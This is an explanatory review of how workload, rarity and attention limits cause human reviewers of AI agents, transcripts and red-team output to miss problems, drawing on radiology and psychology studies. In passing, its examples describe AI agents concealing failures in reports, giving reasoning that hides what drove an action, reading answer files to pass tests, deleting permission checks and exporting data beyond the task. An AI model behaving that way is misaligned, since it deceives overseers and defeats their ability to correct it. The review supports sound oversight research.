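# Human attention limits under workload and time pressure in AI oversight and red-teaming

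## What must a reviewer notice, and when is a miss a failure of attention?

Hospitals, software companies and public bodies rely on human oversight of AI as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In the interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when its risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

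AI oversight and red-teaming depend on people noticing problems, such as a wrong figure or a dangerous command. People can notice only so much at a time, and less when they have heavy workloads and short deadlines. Researchers have studied the resulting errors for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, but research on people who oversee modern AI systems is much newer.

### Four kinds of oversight work

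A reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's actions, outputs or records and can accept, reject or escalate them. The word covers several different jobs.

One is approving an action before it runs, which arises mostly with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. In the loop that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a large language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Developers can build approval checkpoints into that software, which halt the loop until a person answers yes or no. For example, a coding agent that is freeing disk space might ask to delete a folder called "old_data". The reviewer has to notice that the path leads to the live server and not to a test copy. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi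 (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, answering even one such request well takes an expert's grasp of the task, some foresight about side effects, and a working memory of the agent's plan and what it has already done. The person answering is usually also the user, who wants the job finished.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished work. In their experiment, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. A fault that the available checks do not reveal is a silent defect. When a check fails, the reviewer knows there is something to find. But a function that drops the last row of a table without raising an error looks like working code, so the reviewer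 has to become suspicious without any prompting.

Other reviewers read transcripts, the stored records of what a model read, wrote and did during a task. An evaluator might open the transcript of a model that did well on a programming test and find, two thousand lines in, that the model had read a file containing the answers. No harm is imminent, so the evaluator can stop and go back. Transcripts are difficult to review because of their content, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a dense mixture of natural-language reasoning, tool choices, plans and exchanges between software components. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person can halt or override a single output, from systemic oversight, where people look across many tasks and then retrain or redesign the system. Transcript reading mostly serves systemic oversight.

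Red teams deliberately try to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses, so they have to create the situations they inspect. A tester may spend an hour rewording a request that the model ought to refuse and get one more refusal. They may then move on without noticing that this refusal quoted the operator's confidential instructions, which is a different failure from the one they were trying to produce.

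### Misses, false alarms and the evidence a reviewer wants

The eyes take in far more than the mind can identify at once. Attention selects some of it for full processing, and the rest gets little or none. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity and time. When workload is high, less of both is left for anything the person did not set out to find. Someone absorbed in one task can even fail to see a plainly visible, unexpected object, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

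A miss is a real problem that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer reports as a problem. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell signals from noise, covers both errors together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring in general as a search for cues that something is wrong, in which evidence accumulates until it justifies intervening.

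An invented example shows why both kinds of error matter. Three reviewers each check the same 100 pieces of AI work, of which 10 contain a real problem and 90 are sound.

| | Problems caught | Problems missed | False alarms | Sound items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 7 | 3 | 6 | 84 |
| Reviewer B | 9 | 1 | 21 | 69 |
| Reviewer C | 5 | 5 | 12 | 78 |

B missed the fewest problems. But B reported 30 items and A reported 13, and B's two extra catches came with 15 extra false alarms. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives two terms for describing this difference. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart at all. The criterion is the tendency to favour one response over the other, which for a reviewer means how much evidence they want before reporting a problem.

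To compute d′, one converts the share of problems caught and the share of sound items wrongly reported into standard normal scores (z) and subtracts:

d′ = z(share of problems caught) − z(share of sound items reported)

For A this is z(0.70) − z(0.067), or 0.52 + 1.50, about 2.0. For B it is 1.28 + 0.73, also about 2.0. So A and B tell good work from bad equally well, but B needs less evidence to report a problem. C scores 1.1. C misses more problems than A and raises twice as many false alarms, as one might expect from a person reading the same items while partly distracted. The formula assumes that the evidence from sound and faulty items follows two bell curves of equal width. The measure is also rough with only 10 problems, because one more catch would raise A's score by 0.3.

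A strict criterion can be reasonable. The criterion should depend on the benefits and harms of each outcome, so a reviewer whose false alarms each delay a release by a day has reason to want more evidence than one who can send work back without delaying anything. Reviewers also have reason to want more evidence when problems are rare. A reviewer with many misses may therefore have noticed many of the problems and let them pass.

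### From cue to action

To stop a problem, a reviewer must have a cue to it available, look at the cue, recognise it as relevant, and act on it. Gaube and colleagues divide the process similarly. They say monitoring requires information availability, detection and interpretation. For intervention, they add that the overseer must be capable, which includes having authority, skill and willingness, and that intervening must be feasible within the time and cost the situation allows.

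In the example of the deleted folder, the review can fail at any step. The window may cut the path short and hide the server's name. The reviewer may read the folder's name but skip the path, or read the path without registering which server it belongs to. They may also see the danger, suspect that they have misunderstood the setup, and click "approve" because a colleague is waiting.

The best evidence that failures of search, recognition and decision are separate comes from radiology, where a camera can record where a reader's eyes went. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes Kundel and Nodine's study of radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classed a miss as a search error if the radiologist's eyes never settled near the nodule, a recognition error if the eyes settled within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600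 milliseconds, and a decision error if the eyes settled there for longer. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the cut-off between recognition and decision errors at about half a second, and reports that researchers have traditionally found the three types in roughly equal numbers across bone, breast and lung images.

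*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* infers that failing to look at a target is only one reason for missing it. On Kundel and Nodine's figures, a tool that only steered the eyes could have addressed less than a third of the errors. The exact shares should not be applied to AI oversight. The time limit is a convention, since a long look does not prove that the reader recognised anything, and the older recordings come from single flat images. Reviewers have more opportunity to look without recognising when they read a transcript, because the telling detail may make sense only beside another line several pages earlier.

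### Misses with other causes

Some misses have nothing to do with attention, because the information never reached the reviewer. Reid and colleagues give a case that will become more common as companies let their agents deal with each other. Each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation, so a reviewer who reads every line at one company may still not learn what the other company's agent did. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents' reports that conceal failures, and to written reasoning that does not reflect what drove an action. Reading such a report more slowly will not help much. If the failure appears in a log the reviewer could have opened, the case is less clear and depends largely on whether they had time and a reason to open it.

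A reviewer can also miss a problem through lack of expertise rather than inattention. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates perceptual errors, where the radiologist fails to identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect, from cognitive errors, where the radiologist identifies it but misjudges what it means. It puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%. An experienced developer who supervises an agent in an unfamiliar programming language is prone to cognitive errors, because they can look at a faulty line for five minutes without recognizing that it is wrong.

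Deference to the machine is harder to separate from inattention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, is more precise about the mechanism: people use the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the automation failed to flag it, as when a reviewer passes a transcript because a monitoring program raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as by blocking a harmless action that the program marked as an attack.

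Some reliance on an automated aid is sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* shows that a person with such an aid does best with two criteria, a lenient one for items the aid has flagged and a stricter one for the rest. Reliance becomes automation bias when the aid's output replaces the person's own search for evidence.

Automation complacency is about how often people check. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds general agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. A reviewer who opens every tenth log when the job calls for every second one is complacent in this sense, regardless of how they would have judged the logs they skipped.

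High workload encourages both complacency and automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Checking the machine takes time from other work, and a machine that has been right so far seems the safest thing to neglect. Busy people also gain the most from a ready-made answer, so they are more tempted to accept the machine's verdict unexamined. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under high workload may also stop tracking how reliable the system is and fall back on their earlier opinion of it, but this is conjecture because the participants in that study had only one task. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* provides some more direct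 support for an effect of workload, as participants resolved fewer of the conflicts that automation had missed when their workload was above their own average.

The 2010 review concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. It found both in experts as well as novices, and reported that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them. If the review is right, this awareness will not be enough to prevent automation bias.

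### A test for attentional misses

An organisation can test whether attention was at fault by giving two groups of equally skilled reviewers the same material and the same time. One group does the usual job. The other first gets a short briefing on the type of problem to look for, such as actions outside the project folder, but not on where it is. If the briefed reviewers find the problem easily and the others miss it, attention was the likely cause, because the cue was there and people of that skill could understand it. If both groups miss it, the information was more likely absent or too difficult, or nobody had long enough.

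The comparison can mislead in a few ways. A briefing that gives away the location proves very little, since almost anything looks obvious once a reviewer knows where to look. The radiologists' category of errors "visible in retrospect" has the same weakness. Briefed reviewers may also report more of everything. If their catches and false alarms rise together, as from reviewer A to reviewer B in the table, the briefing has loosened their criterion without changing their sensitivity. A briefing that explains why a certain command is dangerous also gives reviewers expertise as well as directing their attention.

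Testing for deference requires a separate comparison, with the same workload but without the machine's verdict on the screen. If reviewers then find the problem, they had been relying on the verdict. But the workload may have led them to rely on it, and a second trial with the verdict restored and more time would help show whether it did.

Real cases often mix these causes. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. One participant did so knowingly and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another, when very busy, "might not even realize" it. The first account describes a decision not to check and the second a lapse, but an interface log could show the same quick click for both. Causes can also combine in a single review. A reviewer might have two minutes for a 400-line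 log, a summary from the agent stating that all tests passed, and a shaky knowledge of the programming language. If the reviewer misses a serious error, the record of that one approval can't isolate a single cause. An investigator would have to repeat the review with more time, without the summary, or with a more expert reader, and see which change led to the error being caught.

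## Why do people overlook things in plain sight?

Psychologists began studying unattended information in the 1950s and disagreed for decades about how far the mind processes it. Supporters of early selection held that attention filters information by simple physical features before the mind works out what it means. Supporters of late selection held that the mind identifies everything, and that people then forget or fail to act on whatever they were ignoring. Treisman and Geffen had people tap the table as soon as a target word came up, which left little time for forgetting. They caught 87% of the target words they were attending to and 8% of the others. That result favours early selection, but in other experiments people clearly processed information they were ignoring.

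### Perceptual load theory

The psychologist Nilli Lavie proposed that whether people perceive things outside their main task depends on how demanding that task is. *Blinded by the load* (Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou, 2014) explains why. Perception has a limited capacity, and people can give the main task first use of it. But they cannot switch perception off, so any capacity left over automatically goes to other things in view, including things they are trying to ignore. If the main task uses all the capacity, people do not perceive the rest. Perceptual load is the amount of capacity the main task uses. Experimenters raise it by adding more varied items to a display or by asking for a finer judgement of the same items.

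Distraction and noticing the unexpected may draw on the same spare capacity. A reviewer skimming a short, simple log would have some left over, and would notice a chat notification as readily as a warning in the margin. A reviewer comparing two dense columns of figures may perceive neither.

Much of the early evidence came from the flanker task, in which people identify a target letter while ignoring another letter, the flanker, next to it. *Sugar ingestion and dichotic listening* describes a version in which participants pressed one key for a z and another for an x. When the target was a z and the flanker an X, the flanker corresponded to the wrong key, and people answered more slowly than when the two letters matched. The flanker slowed people when the target appeared alone, but not when it appeared among five other letters. According to Lavie, finding the target among the other letters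 used up the capacity that would otherwise have gone to the flanker.

Load on working memory, where people hold information for immediate use, tends to have the opposite effect. People need working memory to keep their priorities in order, so someone who is also memorising a string of digits is worse at ignoring irrelevant things. Konstantinou, Beal and colleagues (2014) contrast the two kinds of load in *Working memory load and distraction*. However, in *Increasing Working Memory Load Reduces Processing of Cross-Modal Task-Irrelevant Stimuli*, a heavier memory load made people process irrelevant stimuli less. *Auditory selective attention under working memory load* describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which the effect depended on whether the remembered material was the same kind as the target or the distractor. A reviewer who must remember an agent's plan and its last ten steps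 while reading dense output carries both kinds of load, and the theory gives no clear prediction for that combination.

### The dilution objection

Tsal and Benoni objected that a crowded display both makes the target harder to find and puts more letters on the screen. The extra letters might weaken the flanker's effect by competing with it for representation in the brain, however easy the search is. They called this dilution. To separate the two explanations, they kept the extra letters but made the target easy to pick out by its colour or position. *Perceptual load vs. dilution* reports that the flanker had no effect in these displays, although the task was easy and should have left spare capacity.

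Benoni and Tsal (2013), in *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load*, found further support in an experiment by Johnson and colleagues. Participants looked for an X or an N among five other letters, either all O's or a mixture. In half of the conditions, a cue showed them where the target would be.

| Other letters | Cue to position | Average response time | Slowing from a conflicting flanker |
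|---|---|---|---|
| All O's | No | 584 ms | 65 ms |
| Mixed | No | 775 ms | 11 ms |
| All O's | Yes | 490 ms | 8 ms |
| Mixed | Yes | 500 ms | 11 ms |

With mixed letters, the flanker slowed responses by 11 milliseconds whether the task was hard or easy. Benoni and Tsal conclude that the letters, not the difficulty of the search, reduced the slowing. The comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because the cue also cut the slowing among the O's from 65 milliseconds to 8. Knowing where to look may therefore have been enough to exclude the flanker.

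Defenders of load theory reply with experiments that keep the display the same and change only the judgement. *Dissociating compatibility effects and distractor costs in the additional singleton paradigm* argues that if the letters are identical in the easy and hard conditions, the potential for dilution is also identical, so something else must cause any difference between the conditions. Benoni and Tsal answer that once researchers control for dilution, a harder task makes the flanker interfere more. They also complain that nobody has a measure of perceptual load that is independent of the results. When Lavie and Cox found that going from one letter to four slowed people down without reducing interference, they concluded that four letters were still within capacity. With that reasoning, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

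The dispute is still open. Benoni (2025), in *Does the absence of the load effect imply the absence of the dilution effect?*, treats load and dilution as separate influences that can work against each other. She also describes a 2024 experiment by Eayrs and colleagues that fits poorly with load theory. Crowded displays reduced interference only when participants expected crowding and had already experienced it.

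### Harder tasks and missed objects

Flanker experiments measure delays of a few dozen milliseconds, but for oversight it matters more whether people notice an object at all. The evidence that load affects this is easier to interpret. In a study by Cartwright-Finch and Lavie, which *Establishing gaze markers of perceptual load during multi-target visual search* summarises, people looked at a cross and judged either which of its lines was blue or which was slightly longer. Those making the harder judgement about length were less likely to detect an object that appeared off to the side. Lavie and colleagues report a similar result for people tracking moving letters. When the letters moved slowly, 71% noticed an unexpected cross travelling over the screen, compared with 32% when the letters moved fast.

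People might have seen the object and forgotten it before the surprise question, or been reluctant to mention something they had barely seen. Macdonald and Lavie dealt with both possibilities by telling people in advance to look for the extra object, a small squiggle. In some of their experiments, people reported it before answering the main task. Sensitivity (d′) to the squiggle was still lower when the main task was harder. So a demanding task makes people worse at detecting an object even when they are looking for it.

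*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a more realistic case. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About nine in ten noticed the suture in both groups. Dilution cannot explain the difference, because counting added nothing to the picture. However, people who spotted one stray object may have started looking for others, so the exact rates are uncertain.

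### Gorillas and tumours

In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes made by the team in white. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene for five seconds.

People are much more likely to miss something when it resembles what they are filtering out. In an experiment reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), participants counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a display. When an extra shape had the colour they were tracking, 29% missed it, compared with 87% when it had the colour they were ignoring.

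Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) had 24 radiologists scroll through five sets of lung scans in search of nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last set contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. According to Hults and colleagues, eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. The study also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla.

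Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists miss realistic, medically important findings when looking for something else. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues report that 66% of the radiologists missed the breast mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. More of them may have missed the mass because it lay outside the chest wall, where someone looking for lung nodules has little reason to search.

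Hults and colleagues doubt that this was inattentional blindness in the strict sense. They reserve the term for objects that people have no reason to expect and that are irrelevant to their task, whereas radiologists know that scans sometimes contain incidental findings. By the same standard, many misses in AI oversight would be failures of divided attention, because a reviewer told to report anything harmful expects problems in general, even if not the one that occurs.

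Expecting danger in general only partly protects people from overlooking a hazard. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether driving conditions were safe. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and over half did not see an adult or child standing close to the road.

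Expecting something specific helps much more. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two others, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. The study used a realistic task, and it is close to the comparison between briefed and unbriefed reviewers that would identify attention as the cause of a miss.

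### Does expertise help?

Experience helps less than one might hope. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. The uncertainty around this difference is wide enough that expertise may give no benefit, or even a small disadvantage. Whether the item was relevant to the experts' field made little difference. In the study by Williams and colleagues, years of experience did not predict who noticed the breast mass.

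The average covers large differences between experts and novices, in both directions. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers, who have learned to look for guns. But when anaesthetists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists, who were probably concentrating on the heart and lungs. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. They regard this as a sign of skill, since the analysts have learned to filter out everything irrelevant to matching prints.

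An experienced security engineer may therefore quickly spot a leaked password in an agent's log but be no better than anyone else at noticing that the agent has been sending rude emails to a supplier. Hiring for general mental ability is unlikely to fix this. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which standard measures of cognitive ability, such as working memory tests, did little to predict who noticed unexpected objects.

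### A stray sentence in a medical report

People who oversee AI mostly read, and the study closest to their work used text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians at teaching conferences a packet of four radiology reports, each describing some real disease. The physicians had three minutes per report and used a form to describe any abnormalities, grade their seriousness and suggest what to do next.

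In one report, the experimenters inserted an out-of-place sentence between a statement about the bones and another about the spine. Some physicians got "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", a normal result from an eye examination. The others got a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead."

Of the 46 physicians who had the medical sentence, 10 (21.7%) reported it, compared with 33 of the 44 (75.0%) who had the television quote. The paper's text prints both counts as fractions of 43, the number of physicians who reported either sentence, and its methods section swaps the labels of the two packets. The percentages are correct only if the groups were 46 and 44 and the labels are those in the paper's table of the two sentences.

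Kates and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each sentence stands out. A reader can reject the television quote on its vocabulary and tone alone. The sentence about pupils uses medical words, follows the clipped style of a report and gives a reassuring result. A reader has to ask how a scan of the body could show that pupils react to light to notice the error, and nothing in the wording prompts that question.

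In the bouncing squares task, by contrast, people were better at noticing a shape that resembled what they were tracking. But they only had to see the extra shape, whereas a reader can take in every word of a sentence and still not realise that it is in the wrong document. In the terms used for radiologists' errors, such a miss would be a failure of recognition more than of search.

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct the date format in a customer database, and the agent's log contains the line "Exported customer table to external backup". The line looks routine because companies make backups all the time. It is alarming only to someone who remembers that the task gave the agent no reason to export anything. A line of gibberish would probably attract more attention, even though it would matter less. A company that tests its reviewers by planting absurd lines in logs could therefore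 overestimate how well they read.

The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody asked the physicians directly whether they had noticed a stray sentence. The physicians were asked to list abnormalities on a form, and the sentence about pupils describes a normal finding. A physician could have seen it, assumed that someone had pasted it in by mistake, and left it off the form. The true rate of noticing could therefore be higher than 21.7%, and the gap smaller. However, in pilot testing, colleagues who knew about the inserted text found it readily when they looked for it.

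Few of the physicians who noticed the sentence seem to have treated it as a reason to act. Only one said that they would contact the radiology department. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. That reaction is reasonable for a television quote at a conference, but a stray sentence in a real report could mean that someone has mixed up two patients' records, and the mistake may go uncorrected if the reader laughs it off.

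### What do people perceive of the things they miss?

Experiments on inattentional blindness usually count people as blind to an object if they say they noticed nothing. Nartker and colleagues tested this assumption in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants compared the arms of a cross, and on the last trial a red line appeared to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, when guessing would give 50%. In a later experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

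Some participants in three of the experiments saw no extra object, which allowed Nartker and colleagues to measure the criterion as well as sensitivity. The usual formula for the criterion, c, uses the same two quantities as d′:

c = −½ [z(share who say yes when an object is present) + z(share who say yes when none is)]

A response criterion of zero means no preference for either answer, and a positive value means a preference for "no". In the final experiment, 71% of people who were shown a display with an extra object said yes, as did about 7% of those who were not. Converting these rates to z-scores gives a criterion of −½ (0.55 − 1.45), or 0.45. People therefore need a fair amount of evidence before they will say that they noticed something. They may doubt what they saw, or worry that admitting it would suggest they had neglected the task.

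Nartker and colleagues think their results challenge the view that inattention abolishes perception. They suggest that inattention may only weaken awareness. The results do not settle this, since people might also guess correctly from information that never became conscious. The effects are also small when an object moves among others for several seconds. In the final experiment, people who denied noticing the object had a d′ of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, which means about 52 and 55 correct answers out of 100 for someone with no bias. They did no better than chance on its location. These figures describe groups, so they do not show that any particular person retained information about the object.

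For a reviewer, the difference between seeing a problem faintly and not seeing it at all matters only if the faint impression can lead to a report. Reviewers have to raise problems unprompted, without being told that there was one and asked which half of the log it was in. A reviewer who has only a weak impression and prefers to say "no" usually won't report the problem.

More specific questions might bring out some of this information. In an experiment described by Hults and colleagues, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver containing a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve. Only 4 said yes when asked if they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 reported the screw or the nerve when the questions became more specific. Some of them may have just agreed with a leading question, which can't be ruled out because there was no comparison group without the objects.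 Still, asking a reviewer "Did the agent send data outside the company?" would probably recover more than asking "Any concerns?", if only because it gives the reviewer a reason to look again.

### From scans to code and logs

The case for applying load theory to reading is weaker because text stays on the screen, whereas many displays in load experiments lasted a fraction of a second. Makovski, Hommel and Humphreys (2014), in *Early and late selection*, report work by Roper and Vecera in which flankers affected people even under high load when the display stayed up for longer. Someone reading a log at their own pace is unlikely to run out of perceptual capacity the way someone glimpsing six letters does. Without an independent measure of load, nobody can say whether a 400-line code change counts as high load.

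Keeping something on the screen longer does not guarantee that people will notice it. The physicians could have gone back to the stray sentence at any point in their three minutes, but many probably had no reason to, because the report made sense without a second look.

Medical scans made up of many image slices are a better model for long logs than single pictures, since the reader has to scroll and sees only a small part at a time. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, note that a chest scan can contain 1,000 images, and that a nodule of 4 to 10 millimetres takes up 0.01% or less of the volume. Readers are generally more accurate with such scans than with flat images, but they take much longer and look at a smaller share of the material. A full transcript may involve a similar trade-off, since it contains more of the evidence than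 a summary but the reviewer will read a smaller share of it.

Finding one problem can also lead people to miss the next. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports a collection of 1,269 radiology errors, 22% of which occurred after the radiologist had found a first abnormality and failed to look for more. Another 7% involved abnormalities outside the area of interest, many of them on the first or last image of a series. Williams and Drew say that missed second findings probably have several causes, and that later research has cast doubt on the explanation that people stop searching once they have something to report. A reviewer who finds a failed test near the top of a log could similarly miss problems in the rest of it.

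The percentages from these experiments are not reliable estimates of how often AI reviewers miss things. Kates and colleagues tested only two sentences in one position in one report. Unlike a medical report, code can be run, although a programmer can print the value that reveals a fault and still misread it. The general pattern seems most likely to carry over: people overlook visible things that fall outside their current goal, expertise doesn't reliably protect them, and plausible wording makes a problem easier to let through.

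Most of these experiments also add something that should not be there, such as a gorilla, a swab or a sentence. In code and logs, the problem is often something missing, like a permission check the agent deleted or a test it never ran. The closest case to this in the review by Hults and colleagues is a video of a simulated cardiac arrest in which the patient's oxygen supply had come loose. Of 142 viewers, 108 missed it, including 30 of the 43 with expert training in resuscitation.

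## Why are rare problems missed more often, and does long watching make it worse?

Most experiments on inattentional blindness surprise each person only once, whereas reviewers do the same work all day and nearly everything they check is free of problems. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a similar rarity in breast cancer screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. An agent that a company trusts enough to deploy may cause serious problems just as rarely. People miss a larger share of problems when prevalence, the share of items that contain a problem, is low. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

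### The best criterion for rare problems

Signal detection theory predicts that even a rational reviewer who never gets tired will miss a larger share of problems when they are rare. Suppose the reviewer's impression of how suspicious an item is can be written as a number, x. For sound items, x follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For real problems, it follows a curve of the same width centred on d′, the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer reports every item whose x is above a cut-off, k. Because the two curves overlap, any cut-off produces both misses and false alarms.

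To make as few errors as possible, the reviewer should report an item whenever it is more likely to be a problem than not. Before the reviewer looks, the odds that an item is a problem are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The impression x multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two curves' heights at x, which is e^(d′x − d′²/2). The item is more likely than not to be a problem once the product exceeds 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

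k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two curves. The rest of the formula is the criterion c, which is zero when half of the items are problems and rises as they become rarer. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the results are:

| Share of items with a problem | Best cut-off (k) | Problems missed | Sound items reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
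| 2% | 2.95 | 83% | 0.16% |

Sensitivity is the same in all three rows, and only the criterion changes.

This strict cut-off is rational if the aim is to make the fewest errors, but that is a poor aim for oversight. Among 1,000 items with 20 problems, a reviewer who kept the cut-off at 1 would miss about 3 problems and report about 155 sound items. Moving the cut-off to 2.95 would mean missing about 17 problems and reporting one or two sound items, which reduces the total from nearly 160 errors to 18. A reviewer who approved everything unread would do almost as well by this count, with 20 errors, all of them missed problems.

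In oversight, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If it does m times as much harm, the best cut-off becomes d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(pm))/d′. At a prevalence of 2%, the best cut-off returns to 1 only if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as harmful, a reviewer using the best cut-off still misses 42% of the problems and reports about 36 sound items per 1,000. To miss only 16%, an organisation has to accept about nine false alarms for every problem caught, unless it can make the problems easier to recognise.

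People may give the consequences of their decisions less weight than the formula requires. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two were opposed. The consequences of an error may also be different for reviewers than for their employer. A false alarm quickly brings a complaint from the colleague whose work it held up, while a miss may harm a stranger months later.

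### How often people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, see-through photographs, somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

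*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one. Their criterion for doing so was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger effects, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also reports that trained observers miss rare targets.

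People seem to respond to how rare each kind of target is, not only to how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reports failed tests every day could therefore miss an agent's first attempt to hide one.

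Feedback makes the shift larger. When people are told after every trial whether they were right, they mostly hear that nothing was there. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and widen the category as examples get rarer, which Levari and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who has seen no dangerous commands for weeks might start reporting harmless ones. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback has mostly weakened the usual effect without reversing it.

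Reviewers of AI systems often hear about their false alarms, but many of their misses are never discovered. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people became more willing to report a target after false feedback exaggerated their misses. Hearing mainly about false alarms might make reviewers less willing to report problems, though none of these studies tested this.

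### Are the misses just hasty answers?

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many people in such experiments see the target, but only after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They ran a similar search for tools with 20 people and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key | False alarms, no correction key |
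|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

People who could press a key to correct their answers initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but they caught most of these mistakes within moments. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence makes no difference when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as the tools became rarer, and ten people are too few to rule out a real effect.

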